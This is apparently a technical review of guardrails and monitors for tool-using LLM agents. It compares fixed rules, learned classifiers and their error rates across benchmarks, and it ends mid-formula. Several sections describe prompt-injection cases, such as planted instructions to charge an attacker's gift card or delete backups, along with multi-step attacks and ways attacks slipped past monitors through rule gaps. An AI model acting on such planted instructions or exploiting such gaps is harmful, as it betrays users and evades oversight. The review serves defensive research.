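# Failure modes of rule-based and learned guardrails for tool-using LLM agents

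## How agent guardrails work and how their errors are counted

A tool-using agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a command shell, a database, an email account or a payment service. The model proposes a call, software runs it and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next call. Because the calls act on real systems, a mistake can delete a file or send money to the wrong person. A guardrail is a component outside the agent that checks a proposed call, or a whole plan of calls, before it runs. It can allow the action, block it, hold it for a person to confirm, or send it back to the agent for revision.

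Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up the old log files on a company server. The agent proposes three calls: list the files in the log folder that are more than 90 days old, delete them, and message the operations team about it. Each call consists of a tool's name and its arguments. For the deletion, these are a delete tool, a folder and an age limit. The guardrail checks the proposed calls before they run. If it checks the whole plan at once, it has to approve or block the deletion before the listing has returned any file names. If it checks one call at a time, it can use the listing to check the deletion, but by then the earlier calls have already run.

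A guardrail's inputs, which at minimum are the tool call and its arguments, limit how accurate its verdict can be. If the inputs also include the user's request, the guardrail can check, for example, that the user asked for a deletion. If they include the trajectory, the record of messages, calls and results so far, it can check that the files to be deleted are the ones an earlier listing returned. But tool results can also expose the guardrail to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in outside text, such as a web page or an email, to redirect the agent from the user's task. This text can mislead a guardrail as easily as an agent. Some designs therefore leave out tool results, including the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

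A rule is a fixed, human-written condition that always gives the same verdict on the same input. A rule for the log server might block any deletion outside the temporary folder, which would stop the deletion but allow the listing and the message. Real rule sets are much larger. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a test of monitors for coding agents, includes one monitor built from 847 text patterns taken from published security rules and another built from 23 categories of constraint, such as a ban on network calls to domains outside an approved list.

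A learned classifier is a model that estimates how likely an action is to be harmful. Its developer usually trains it on labelled examples and then picks a threshold above which the guardrail stops the action. If the classifier scored the log deletion 0.3 and the threshold were 0.5, the call would run. Lowering the threshold would stop more harmful calls but also more harmless ones.

An LLM judge is also a learned classifier, but the developer creates it by prompting a general language model for a verdict. A judge given the request and the plan might detect that the user never defined "old" and trigger a request for confirmation. Felicia and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini with a safety prompt as the judge. It evaluated each step in context and returned a yes-or-no verdict with a confidence score.

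A hybrid guardrail uses both rules and a learned classifier to reach a verdict. It is usually a cascade, in which rules allow or block the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a judge. In the log server example, the rules would allow the listing and pass the deletion to the judge, and the user would be asked a question.

Which of these verdicts is right depends on authorisation, meaning permission from the user or the organisation's policy for this action on this target. If the firm lets its engineers clear logs after 90 days, the deletion is harmless and the rule made a mistake. If the firm's auditors need a full year of logs, exactly the same call is harmful and the trained classifier made the mistake.

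### From chat filters to agent guardrails

Early guardrails for language models classified text. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a model from Meta that labels a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe against a list of categories, including violence, sexual content, illegal weapons and criminal planning. Its training examples came from a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and replies. Such a filter has little basis for flagging an agent that deletes logs, because the text of the command isn't offensive.

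*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at a guardrail for actions. It takes four inputs: the operator's safety requirements in plain language, a description of the agent, the user's input, and the log of the agent's reasoning and proposed actions. A language model uses a few stored examples to write a step-by-step plan for the check, then turns the plan into a short program that returns allow or deny. This is an unusual hybrid because the model writes a new rule for each case.

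Xiang and colleagues built two test sets for GuardAgent. One has 316 questions that physicians, nurses and administrators put to a hospital-records agent, about half of which need data that the asker's role may not access. The other has 200 web tasks under six rules, such as no car rental without a driving licence. With GPT-4 as its language model, GuardAgent gave the right verdict on 98.7% of the hospital cases and 90.0% of the web cases. On the web tasks, it wrongly blocked nothing but missed one violation in five.

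A later version of Llama Guard caught 3.1% of the violations in the hospital set and 2.0% in the web set. The comparison is uneven because Llama Guard was not trained on hospital access rights, but it shows that a filter for harmful text cannot replace a check on actions. GPT-4 prompted as a judge, without the code step, is a fairer comparison, and it scored 97.5% on the hospital set and 82.5% on the web set. Xiang and colleagues show one case where the code helped. A nurse's question required both the medication and diagnosis databases, but nurses had no access to the diagnosis database. The prompted judge added that database to the nurse's list of permitted sources and allowed the query, while GuardAgent's program looked up the permission and denied it. In both test sets, however, the guardrail received the full policy and the facts about the user in advance, neither of which the guardrail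 on the log server has.

### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

Every check ends in one of four ways.

| | Action is harmful or unauthorised | Action is harmless and authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail stops it | True positive (TP): a catch | False positive (FP): a wrong block |
| Guardrail allows it | False negative (FN): a missed harm | True negative (TN) |

"Stops" here means any verdict except a plain allow, so an unnecessary request for confirmation also counts as a wrong block. Some studies count only outright refusals, which gives lower false-positive rates for the same behaviour.

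The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless actions that the guardrail stops.
- False-negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of harmful actions that it allows.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), which equals 1 minus the false-negative rate.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of stopped actions that really were harmful.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is the same as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
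- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).

Each of the two error rates is calculated from a single column of the table, so doubling the number of harmless cases changes neither rate if the added cases are of the same kind. Precision, F1 and accuracy combine the columns, so they depend on the proportion of harmful cases in the test set. For example, a guardrail that blocks everything has an F1 of 0.67 when half the cases are harmful and 0.002 when one in a thousand is.

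### When harm is rare

If a guardrail with a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 10% checks 10,000 calls, of which 10 are harmful, it catches 9 of the harmful calls and also stops about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of stopped calls that are harmful, is therefore about 8%. Its accuracy is 99%, which is lower than the 99.9% that a guardrail would score by allowing every call.

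On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless calls, the same guardrail would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.94. On the 10,000 calls its F1 is 0.15. The guardrail itself has not changed at all. If π is the base rate, meaning the share of cases that are harmful, then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

Axelsson (1999) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, saying that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's performance more than its ability to spot intrusions does. With the numbers above, a guardrail that missed nothing would still have a precision of only 9%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 47%.

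The effect on real systems is large. On 108 sessions in which a coding agent went wrong and 108 matching clean ones, Felicia and colleagues measured a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6% for their LLM judge, and 86.1% and 77.8% for the monitor with 847 patterns. The formula turns those rates into precision at any base rate:

| Guardrail | 50% harmful | 8.1% harmful | 2% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
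|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (1% false positives, 90% recall) | 99% | 89% | 65% | 8% |
| LLM judge of Felicia and colleagues | 94% | 60% | 26% | 2% |
| Pattern rules of Felicia and colleagues | 53% | 9% | 2% | 0.1% |

It is hard to know which column applies. Felicia and colleagues regard 8.1% as realistic and composed their larger test set to have that share. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can foresee unethical actions, uses 8%, based on the share of user queries that are malicious, as the nearest available proxy. Neither figure measures how often agents take harmful actions in ordinary use. The true share may be well below both for an agent that does routine office work.

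Published evaluations seldom address the problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven of them and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. None of the evaluations varied this share. Abbasi and colleagues also tested their own detectors, which score finished sessions instead of pending calls, but the arithmetic is the same. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it had an 87.9% chance of scoring a randomly chosen attacked session above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When 2% of sessions contained attacks, this detector's precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

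Precision also depends on the kind of harmless session used in the test. The same detector flagged 11.8% of the plain harmless sessions and 38.7% of the "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the 2% attack rate, its precision was therefore 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were plain and 3.9% when they were all hard negatives. A false-positive rate is only as informative as the harmless sessions used to measure it, because a tester can make it look good or bad by choosing them.

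*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail for production use, points out that a running system's logs record how often the guardrail allowed and blocked actions, which is different from how often it was wrong. To calculate error rates, someone has to establish which actions were harmful. This is tedious but feasible for blocked actions. For allowed actions, it means searching a very large number of harmless calls for a few harmful ones, so false-negative rates measured in use tend to rest on small samples.

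### Errors over a whole session

A guardrail has more chances to make a mistake in a longer session. With a false-positive rate of 1% per call, the chance that 100 harmless calls all pass is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one wrong block. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per call.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they often are not. A rule that wrongly blocks a deletion will block the identical deletion next time. The expected number of wrong blocks in 100 calls is still one, but clustering concentrates them among fewer users.

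Studies report false-alarm rates both per session and per call, which are different quantities. Felicia and colleagues report that their LLM judge raised at least one alarm in 5.6% of clean sessions. Sessions in their dataset average 12.7 steps, so the judge's false-alarm rate per step would be about 0.45% if alarms at different steps were independent. A developer can also choose an alarm threshold to control the per-session rate directly. *E-valuator* (2025), a statistical method for monitoring agents, takes a set of sessions with nothing to flag, records the highest alarm score in each session, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those scores exceeds it.

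Counting by session can also make a guardrail look better than it is. If an alarm anywhere in a harmful session counts as a catch, an alarm on a harmless early step counts too. Felicia and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of the alarms in the sessions their pattern rules "caught" came before the agent had done anything wrong. Counted call by call, those alarms are wrong blocks, and the recall of 86.1% is weak evidence that the rules would have recognised the harmful call when it arrived.

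### Three test sets

*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) contains 569 records of agent sessions across 27 scenarios and 10 types of risk. Human annotators labelled 52.7% of the records unsafe. In the safe records, the agent could have caused harm but did not.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks (440 with variants) in 11 categories of harm, for agents that use simulated tools. In the malicious tasks, the user's own request is harmful, and each has a benign counterpart on the same topic. For example, a task about ordering a forged passport is paired with one about reporting a lost passport to the consulate.

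*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests indirect prompt injection in four simulated settings: office work, Slack, travel booking and banking. It had 97 ordinary user tasks and 629 security cases, and the number of security cases had passed 900 by the time of *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Fixed code checks both whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met, so a defence that blocks everything is recorded as failing the user's tasks.

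F1 can be misleading on R-Judge because a little over half of the benchmark's records are unsafe. A guardrail that called every record unsafe would score an F1 of 69.0%, and a coin toss scores 51.3%. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports an F1 of 69.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model. It flagged every unsafe record, but its precision was only 53.3%, which means it flagged nearly all the safe ones too. A version of Llama Guard in the same comparison had a lower F1 of 56.7%, with a precision of 73.0% and a recall of 46.4%, but its accuracy was higher, at 61.2% against 53.7%. Neither is much use as a guardrail, and F1 alone doesn't show that Llama 3.1 8B flags too many safe records while Llama Guard misses more than half of the unsafe ones.

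AgentHarm and AgentDojo were built to test agents, and researchers have since adapted them to test guardrails. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, uses versions in which the guardrail receives the available tools, the history and one candidate call, and must judge the call before it runs. The user requests the harmful action in AgentHarm but not in AgentDojo. A guardrail that checked only whether an action served the user's request could do well on AgentDojo but would allow every malicious task in AgentHarm. R-Judge leaves out malicious requests and mixes planted instructions with agents' own mistakes. A good score on one of these sets is therefore weak evidence of how a guardrail would do on the others.

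People who build guardrails disagree about whether rules or learned classifiers should decide which actions to block. Some prefer rules because they take little compute, behave predictably, and let anyone read why a call was stopped. Others prefer classifiers because they think no list of patterns can anticipate what agents do or distinguish a dangerous deletion from a routine one. A third group combines the two and expects each to compensate for the other's mistakes. Sceptics consider the choice of mechanism secondary, because neither a rule nor a classifier can judge an action without information about what the user or the organisation authorised, and often nobody has written that down. For example, they would first ask how long a firm has to keep its log files before judging whether an agent may delete them.

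## The case for fixed rules, and where rules go wrong

A rule for an agent has a trigger, a condition and a response. *AgentSpec* (2025), which presents a language for writing such rules, gives an example in which the trigger is a financial transaction, the condition is an amount above some threshold, and the response is to ask the user to confirm. On the log server, the trigger could be an attempt to delete a file, the condition that the file is less than 90 days old, and the response to block the deletion. People who favour rules cite their low cost, predictability and readability, and point out that an agent can't use persuasion to get past them.

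### What rules offer

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) present much of the case for fixed rules in *NOMOS*, which describes a program of the same name that uses a language model to turn a company's written policy into rules. No model is involved after that. Each rule includes the policy sentence it came from. For example, an airline's ban on changing basic economy flights becomes a rule that blocks the flight-change tool when the booking is in basic economy. When the rule blocks a call, the agent receives an error message with the rule and the sentence, and an auditor can later check whether the sentence supports the refusal.

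A NOMOS rule takes microseconds to check. For comparison, Yu and colleagues rebuilt a guardrail in which a language model reads the whole dialogue before each tool call that would change something. Over 250 simulated airline conversations, the guardrail made 347 model calls and lengthened the average simulation by 74%.

NOMOS takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If a planted instruction leads the agent to claim that the user has approved a transfer, the claim has no effect on the verdict, though it could sway an LLM judge reading the same conversation. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) argues similarly against putting the policy in the agent's prompt, which it calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. A prompt guides the model but doesn't guarantee compliance, so the paper recommends a hard mechanism wherever the policy can be defined concretely.

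Because rules give the same result every time for the same input, their failures are also easier to list. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a fixed monitor with two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. Of 156 attacks, 2 got past the monitor with the smaller model and 12 with the larger one. All fourteen belonged to the same task, in which the attack falsified the content of an action that the policy permitted. Only the success rate depended on the model, so a developer can send that one kind of action to a human reviewer, as the paper recommends.

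Rules can also be very effective. Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. The share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for an airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a retailer. These figures depend on how one reads the policy. If it lets a customer confirm several changes at once, the airline's starting figure is 36.8% instead of 66.3%.

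### How LeanGuard turns a policy into a formal check

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, wrote their rules in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They too used τ²-bench, with its airline, retail and telecom policies. A tool based on a language model drafted formal definitions from the text of each policy, and people reviewed and corrected them. The result was 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. The rules cover only the parts of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce, and two of them are stricter than the policy.

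LeanGuard has three kinds of rule. A permit places an action in an authorised class, and a call without a permit never runs. A requirement adds a condition, such as that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. A forbid blocks an action outright. LeanGuard allows a call only if

(at least one permit holds) and (every applicable requirement holds) and (no forbid applies) and (every check runs without error).

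The last condition matters when data are missing. Suppose a rule requires that an order has not been delivered, and the order's status is blank. A carelessly written program might let the call through because the status isn't "delivered". LeanGuard treats the blank as an error and stops the call.

Rules can refer to earlier events as well as the current state. A condition can require that something happened at the previous relevant step, that it happened at least once, or that it has remained true since some event. Such conditions let LeanGuard require an agent to look up a flight before cancelling it.

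In an example from Sankar and colleagues, a customer wants to exchange an item, and an instruction planted in a tool result leads the agent to try to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card without asking the customer. LeanGuard checks the proposed call against a snapshot of the shop's database and a log of earlier events. It denies the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms, and the new call goes through under a confirmation that is valid once and only for that exact call.

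Sankar and colleagues proved that whenever LeanGuard allows a call, the call satisfies the formal policy. The proof rules out bugs in the code that computes the verdict, but it doesn't show that the 45 rules match what the companies meant or that the database snapshot is accurate.

### Why 1,702 stopped calls and only 33 violations

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks. Each model did every task once without a guardrail, once with LeanGuard reporting only that a blocked call had not run, and once with LeanGuard naming the failed rule and giving a hint. LeanGuard blocked 1,702 calls across the two guarded conditions, and none of them ran. The researchers also replayed the unguarded sessions through the rules and found 33 forbidden calls that had run and changed something.

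| Reason for the stop | Example | Calls stopped in guarded sessions | Forbidden calls that changed something in unguarded sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid call | Using a tool on the customer's own device | 551 | 0 |
| Wrong state | Cancelling a flight that has departed | 157 | 14 |
| Wrong order of steps | Cancelling a flight before looking it up | 411 | 17 |
| No authority | Changing an order without the customer's confirmation | 572 | 0 found, but consent not checkable |
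| Prohibited by the policy | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket | 313 | 3 |
| Software fault | An error in handling a price | 72 | Not applicable |

The columns add up to more than 1,702 and 33 because some calls failed for several reasons.

The two totals differ partly because of how they were counted. The 1,702 stops come from 2,780 sessions, and the 33 violations come from 1,390. Agents also retried calls that LeanGuard had denied, so some actions were counted more than once. With bare denials, 983 blocked calls represented 620 distinct actions.

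Many of the blocked calls would have had no effect anyway. In 534 cases the agent wasn't allowed to use the tool, usually because it was trying to operate the customer's device. Unguarded agents also made invalid calls, but none of those took effect. The figure of 33 also excludes calls that only read data, even badly timed ones.

LeanGuard also made 236 stops, 14% of the total, that the benchmark's own policy did not require. Of these, 72 were software faults in the code that connects LeanGuard to the benchmark. The other 164 were calls that broke only the two rules that are stricter than the policy, which Sankar and colleagues left out of the replay. Any of the 236 calls that were otherwise harmless were wrongly blocked.

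However, 33 is a minimum for the number of violations without a guardrail. A replay cannot show whether a customer consented to a change, and missing confirmation accounted for 338 of the stops in the guarded sessions. The true number could therefore be much higher, but the 1,702 stops are not an estimate of it.

### What the checks cost in finished tasks

Agents completed 72.7% of the τ²-bench tasks without a guardrail, 70.9% with denials and feedback, and 68.9% with bare denials. The drop with feedback is small enough to be chance (p = 0.21), while the drop with bare denials probably isn't (p = 0.007). Results varied considerably between models:

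| Model | No guardrail | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All models | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Feedback helped because a rule-based denial can specify what is missing. Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of denied actions that agents later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Only the largest model did worse with feedback than with bare denials, and that may well be noise. It solved 43 tasks only with bare denials, but in 35 of them LeanGuard denied nothing during the feedback run, so feedback can't have caused those failures. Each task ran only once per condition, and the simulated customer behaved differently from run to run.

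With feedback, success on retail tasks fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, a drop that the average obscures. Success on airline and telecom tasks rose slightly. When Sankar and colleagues ran the 4B model four times on each task in the benchmark's official test split, its retail success fell from 86.9% to 75.0%. One of the two overly strict rules, which lets an agent modify each order only once, may be partly responsible, since 158 of the stopped calls broke it.

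On DTap, a second test set that mixes harmless tasks with prompt-injection attacks, success on harmless tasks fell much more, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The success rate of attacks placed directly in the agent's instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%.

Sankar and colleagues configured LeanGuard as read-only for this test, so agents could view records but had no permission to change them. Agents solved 1,918 harmless cases without the guardrail but failed them with it. In 94% of these, LeanGuard's first intervention was to deny a patient registration or some other unauthorized change, such as a booking or a trade. In telecom, where tasks rarely needed changes, success on harmless tasks stayed at 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

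The 12.5% therefore mostly measures the effect of a policy that permits no changes, and is weak evidence about rules in general. If a firm wanted a read-only agent, those blocks would be correct. But Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that this policy also explains much of the low attack rates. A policy that let agents make bookings could let some attacks through as well.

### A low false-positive rate from checks that are not rules

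Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, report far less harm from three checks that they describe as rule-based. One check validates a call's arguments, another looks for required tools that the agent has skipped, and the third looks for irrelevant or redundant calls. Without the checks, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of 580 scenarios, which included customer service, email and calendar tasks. With the checks, it passed 30 of those 151 (19.9%) and failed 2 of the 429 it had previously passed (0.5%).

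These figures are weak evidence for rules because all three checks are LLM judges. Each check has a fixed purpose, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 decides the verdict without fixed written conditions. The same model also generated the scenarios and graded the results, which may have favoured its own checks.

The failures were also mostly ordinary task mistakes. For Claude Opus 4.5 in this setting, 45.8% were missing tool calls, 22.3% repeated calls, 15.4% wrong or missing arguments, 15.3% the wrong tool and 1.2% the wrong order. A typical example is creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. About a third of the scenarios contained a deliberate disruption, such as an error message or a planted instruction, but the 19.9% figure is the rate of repaired tasks and doesn't measure how many unauthorised actions the checks would stop.

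The 0.5% also isn't comparable with a per-call false-positive rate. The checks usually send the agent a correction and let it retry up to twice, so a scenario would count as a pass if a check wrongly flagged a good call but the agent still finished the task. The rate could be higher if each needless correction counted as a wrong block.

### When the condition is broader than the harm

*ToolGuardian* (2026), a paper on a rule-based guardrail, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A flawed rule produces the same error every time. In one trial, NOMOS had to translate an instruction to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. It instead produced a rule that blocked requests for overdue bills, the only bills for which the agent should send them. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule over old sessions, where it blocked 47 of 49 payment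 requests in tasks that the agent had completed successfully.

More often, the rule has the right aim but covers too much. NOMOS turned an instruction to authenticate the customer before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The blocked tools included the two that authenticate the customer, so the agent could never have used any tool. Another draft rule would have required the customer's confirmation just to check a flight's status. Yu and colleagues found structural defects of this general kind in 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the draft retail rules. They removed these defects with simple checks that don't need a language model.

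The rate at which rules fire on harmless work is often cited as evidence that they are too broad. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that general monitoring rules fired on 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo sessions. The figure comes from Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), who replayed recorded sessions through five rules in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Each rule required earlier approval for one type of action: destroying something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device.

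The rules fired in 36 of 123 harmless GPT-4o sessions (29.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0% to 37.8%). In the banking tasks they fired in 79.2% of harmless sessions, because banking agents are meant to move money. They also fired in 70.1% of the sessions in which an attack succeeded. If 2% of sessions contained a successful attack, only about 5% of flagged sessions would contain one.

There are two reasons not to read 29.3% as the wrong-block rate of rules in use. First, Kekatos and colleagues did not run any agents, so the figure measures how often a rule fired, not how many tasks a block would have ruined. Second, the user in an AgentDojo session sends only one message, at the start, and so cannot approve an action the agent proposes later. A rule against unapproved transfers therefore fires on every transfer, which is partly a defect of the test. In τ-bench, the predecessor of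 τ²-bench, Kekatos and colleagues found that the user had given explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of the 1,980 recorded sessions.

Kekatos and colleagues reduced false alarms by making the transfer rule fire only for payees that had not appeared in the account's records. The rule then fired in 24% of harmless banking sessions instead of 44%, while its detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The comparison included only 25 harmless sessions, but false alarms fell for 20 of 22 models and did not change for the other two.

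Even this rule will block the first payment to a new supplier. A similar rule in NOMOS for AgentDojo's banking tasks allows payments only to payees the user has named or paid before. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the payee's account number appears only in that file. The rule blocks payment of the real bill along with payments to the attacker.

### Missing cases

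Rules miss harms their author did not think of. Kekatos and colleagues also tested their five rules on STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of innocent-looking calls leads to a harmful one. In 136 of them, the final action belonged to none of the five types. In these cases, the attackers edited spam filters, changed calendars or added text to existing files.

LeanGuard's policies have gaps too, despite the proofs. Sankar and colleagues had a language model look for policy violations in the guarded sessions, then audited the 88 sessions with feedback that it flagged. Some of the flags were wrong, but others concerned parts of the telecom and retail policies that nobody had turned into rules, including a limit on the total amount of extra data a customer could buy and a requirement to collect all the items before an exchange.

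A rule's wording can also create an unintended exception. Kekatos and colleagues initially treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an approval, intending to match acknowledgements. The letters also occur in "slack", so adding someone to a Slack workspace counted as an approval and switched off the rules for the rest of the session. Fixing this raised detection of successful attacks in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

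Fixed rules can't catch some harm because it lies in the meaning of a text. On R-Judge, where many of the unsafe sessions involve leaked private information or bad advice, the five rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe sessions and 16.3% of safe ones, which is not much better than guessing. LeanGuard has the same limitation. In all 289 DTap attacks that succeeded despite it, the agent changed no records, and the harm was in what it wrote, such as a false diagnosis or a misreported bill.

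### Tools that nobody described

A rule depends on knowing what a call will do. The effects of a tool that deletes a given folder are easy to describe, but a shell command can do almost anything the computer can. LeanGuard requires a description of each tool's effects and stops any call whose effects it cannot work out. On DTap this happened 5,792 times, including 2,728 stops for general shell commands and 835 for orders to buy or sell shares at the market price. LeanGuard stopped these orders because it could not calculate how much money they would commit without a stated price.

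This policy is safe, but it can block legitimate work when agents act mainly through a shell, as many coding agents do. If the agent on the log server deleted old files with a shell command instead of a dedicated tool, LeanGuard would stop it even if the firm had approved the clean-up. If LeanGuard let unknown calls run instead, a harmful command would get through too.

A rule can also fail to apply to a tool without anyone noticing. One NOMOS rule for AgentDojo checked an argument called "recipient", which some Slack tools do not have. So the rule never fired for those tools, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded through a call the guardrail had allowed. Yu and colleagues replaced it with a broader rule that checks any argument naming a target. No attacks then succeeded through an allowed call, but the success rate on harmless tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

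### Conditions that are true but irrelevant

A rule may correctly detect something that has no bearing on whether the action is safe. Zheng and colleagues studied this problem with data that change after an agent reads them but before it acts. Suppose an agent reads that a database snapshot has passed its tests and decides to use it. Before it does, another program updates an audit field in the snapshot's record. The agent's information is now out of date, but the snapshot is still fine. If a test had failed in the meantime, the information would be equally out of date, and the action would be unsafe.

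Zheng and colleagues compared three rules across sixteen operations, such as restarting jobs, deleting files and granting access. The first blocks an action if anything in the system has changed. The second blocks it if the version number of the relevant record has changed. The third checks whether the conditions for the action still hold, regardless of version numbers, for example that the snapshot has passed its tests.

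None of the three rules allowed an unsafe action when the written conditions covered the hazard. In 1,600 trials with harmless changes, the first rule blocked every action, the version rule blocked 80%, and the rule that rechecked the conditions blocked none. The version rule blocked 80% because the experiment was designed so that exactly 80% of the harmless changes altered the record's version number. In practice, the rate would depend on how often such updates happen. In a separate test with sixteen programs making changes at once, the version rule's wrong blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the harmless share of the changes rose from 10% to 70%.

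Rechecking the conditions works only if the rule's author has listed them all. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that they had deliberately left off the list, such as an approval that expires after the agent has read it. The rule that rechecked the conditions blocked none of them. The other two rules each blocked three, because those hazards happened to change the record, and missed two that arose elsewhere in the database.

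One of the two was a file that another job had started to use just before the agent deleted it. Requiring that nothing refer to the file before deletion solved the problem when the job's reference was already in the database, but failed in every trial where the job was still saving its reference as the deletion began. Zheng and colleagues fixed this by making both programs lock the file's record first, so that one had to finish before the other could act.

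## The case for learned classifiers, and where they go wrong

Much of the harm that rules miss depends on what a request, a message or an earlier result means. In an example from *AgentDoG*, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to a contact called Zhang Wei. The agent searches for the name, finds three people (a colleague, a classmate and a gym trainer), guesses that the user means the colleague and sends the money. The tool, the amount and the name all match the request, so only the search results reveal the mistake. A developer could write a rule for ambiguous names, but would have to anticipate the problem.

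People who favour learned classifiers argue that a model can read the whole context and apply what it has learned to cases nobody listed in advance. Results on R-Judge offer some support for the claim about context. The five fixed rules of Kekatos and colleagues did little better than guessing on it. The smallest AgentDoG model, a classifier with 4 billion parameters trained on records of agent sessions, flagged 98.0% of the unsafe sessions. Its precision of 88.0% implies that it also flagged about 15% of the safe ones. The rules had a similar false-positive rate but caught a quarter as many unsafe sessions.

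The best evidence for the second claim comes from *StepGuard*, which trained a classifier on only two sources of risk, malicious user requests and indirect prompt injection, and tested it on six others, including corrupted tool results and misleading tool descriptions. The classifier gave the right verdict in 74.9% of these cases, compared with 49.6% for the same model before training and 76.8% for a version trained on all eight sources. A rule against unapproved transfers, by contrast, would not catch a changed spam filter. However, language models simulated both the training and test cases from the same list of risks, so real sessions may differ more from the training cases than the test cases did.

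Context can also show that a suspicious session is harmless. In one of StepGuard's test cases, a user asks an agent to publish a trading signal for Tesla shares and adds an instruction to claim that regulators are investigating the company for fraud. The agent ignores the instruction and publishes only the real signal. StepGuard correctly classified the session as safe but still recorded the user's message as a source of risk.

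### How StepGuard learns to check a single call

StepGuard is a 4-billion-parameter model that receives the user's request, the available tools, the history and one proposed tool call. It writes a short analysis, then gives a verdict and names the source of any risk. Training it required many labelled calls, but real sessions rarely contain harmful ones. StepGen, a program built to supply training examples, uses a language model to simulate agents, tools and attacks.

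StepGen produces sessions in groups of four. On the log server, the file listing in the first session might contain a planted instruction to delete the backups too, which the agent obeys. The next two sessions are identical until the agent responds to the instruction. In one, the agent refuses to continue, and in the other, it ignores the instruction and deletes only the old logs. The fourth is a separate, harmless session with the same tools.

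The first three sessions begin the same way, so a classifier can't tell them apart from the context alone and has to learn from the action. The fourth is meant to stop it from assuming that any use of a deletion tool is dangerous. Adding such sessions raised StepGuard's F1 from 69.2% to 75.2% on single calls taken from AgentHarm.

Automatic checks discarded most of the simulated data, keeping 1,630 of 5,250 groups in one batch. The same language model, GLM-5.1, simulated the sessions, labelled the steps and scored the quality of the result, so its mistakes about what is harmful could end up in StepGuard.

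In the first stage of training, StepGuard learned to imitate 3,000 worked answers. This made it overcautious: it caught 91.1% of harmful cases but flagged 30.7% of harmless ones. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 4,000 more cases. StepGuard wrote eight answers to each case, and each answer earned 0.5 for the right verdict and another 0.5 if it also named the right source of risk. Training then made the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The size of the push depends on the advantage,

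A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

StepGuard's developers changed this method to reduce the gap between the two kinds of error. They call the result Balance-GRPO, after the standard method, GRPO. It multiplies each advantage by two weights:

A′ = c × ω × A.

The first weight, c, is larger for whichever class has fewer examples in the batch. The second, ω, is larger for the class on which the model is currently less accurate. If the target is equal accuracy, then for harmless cases

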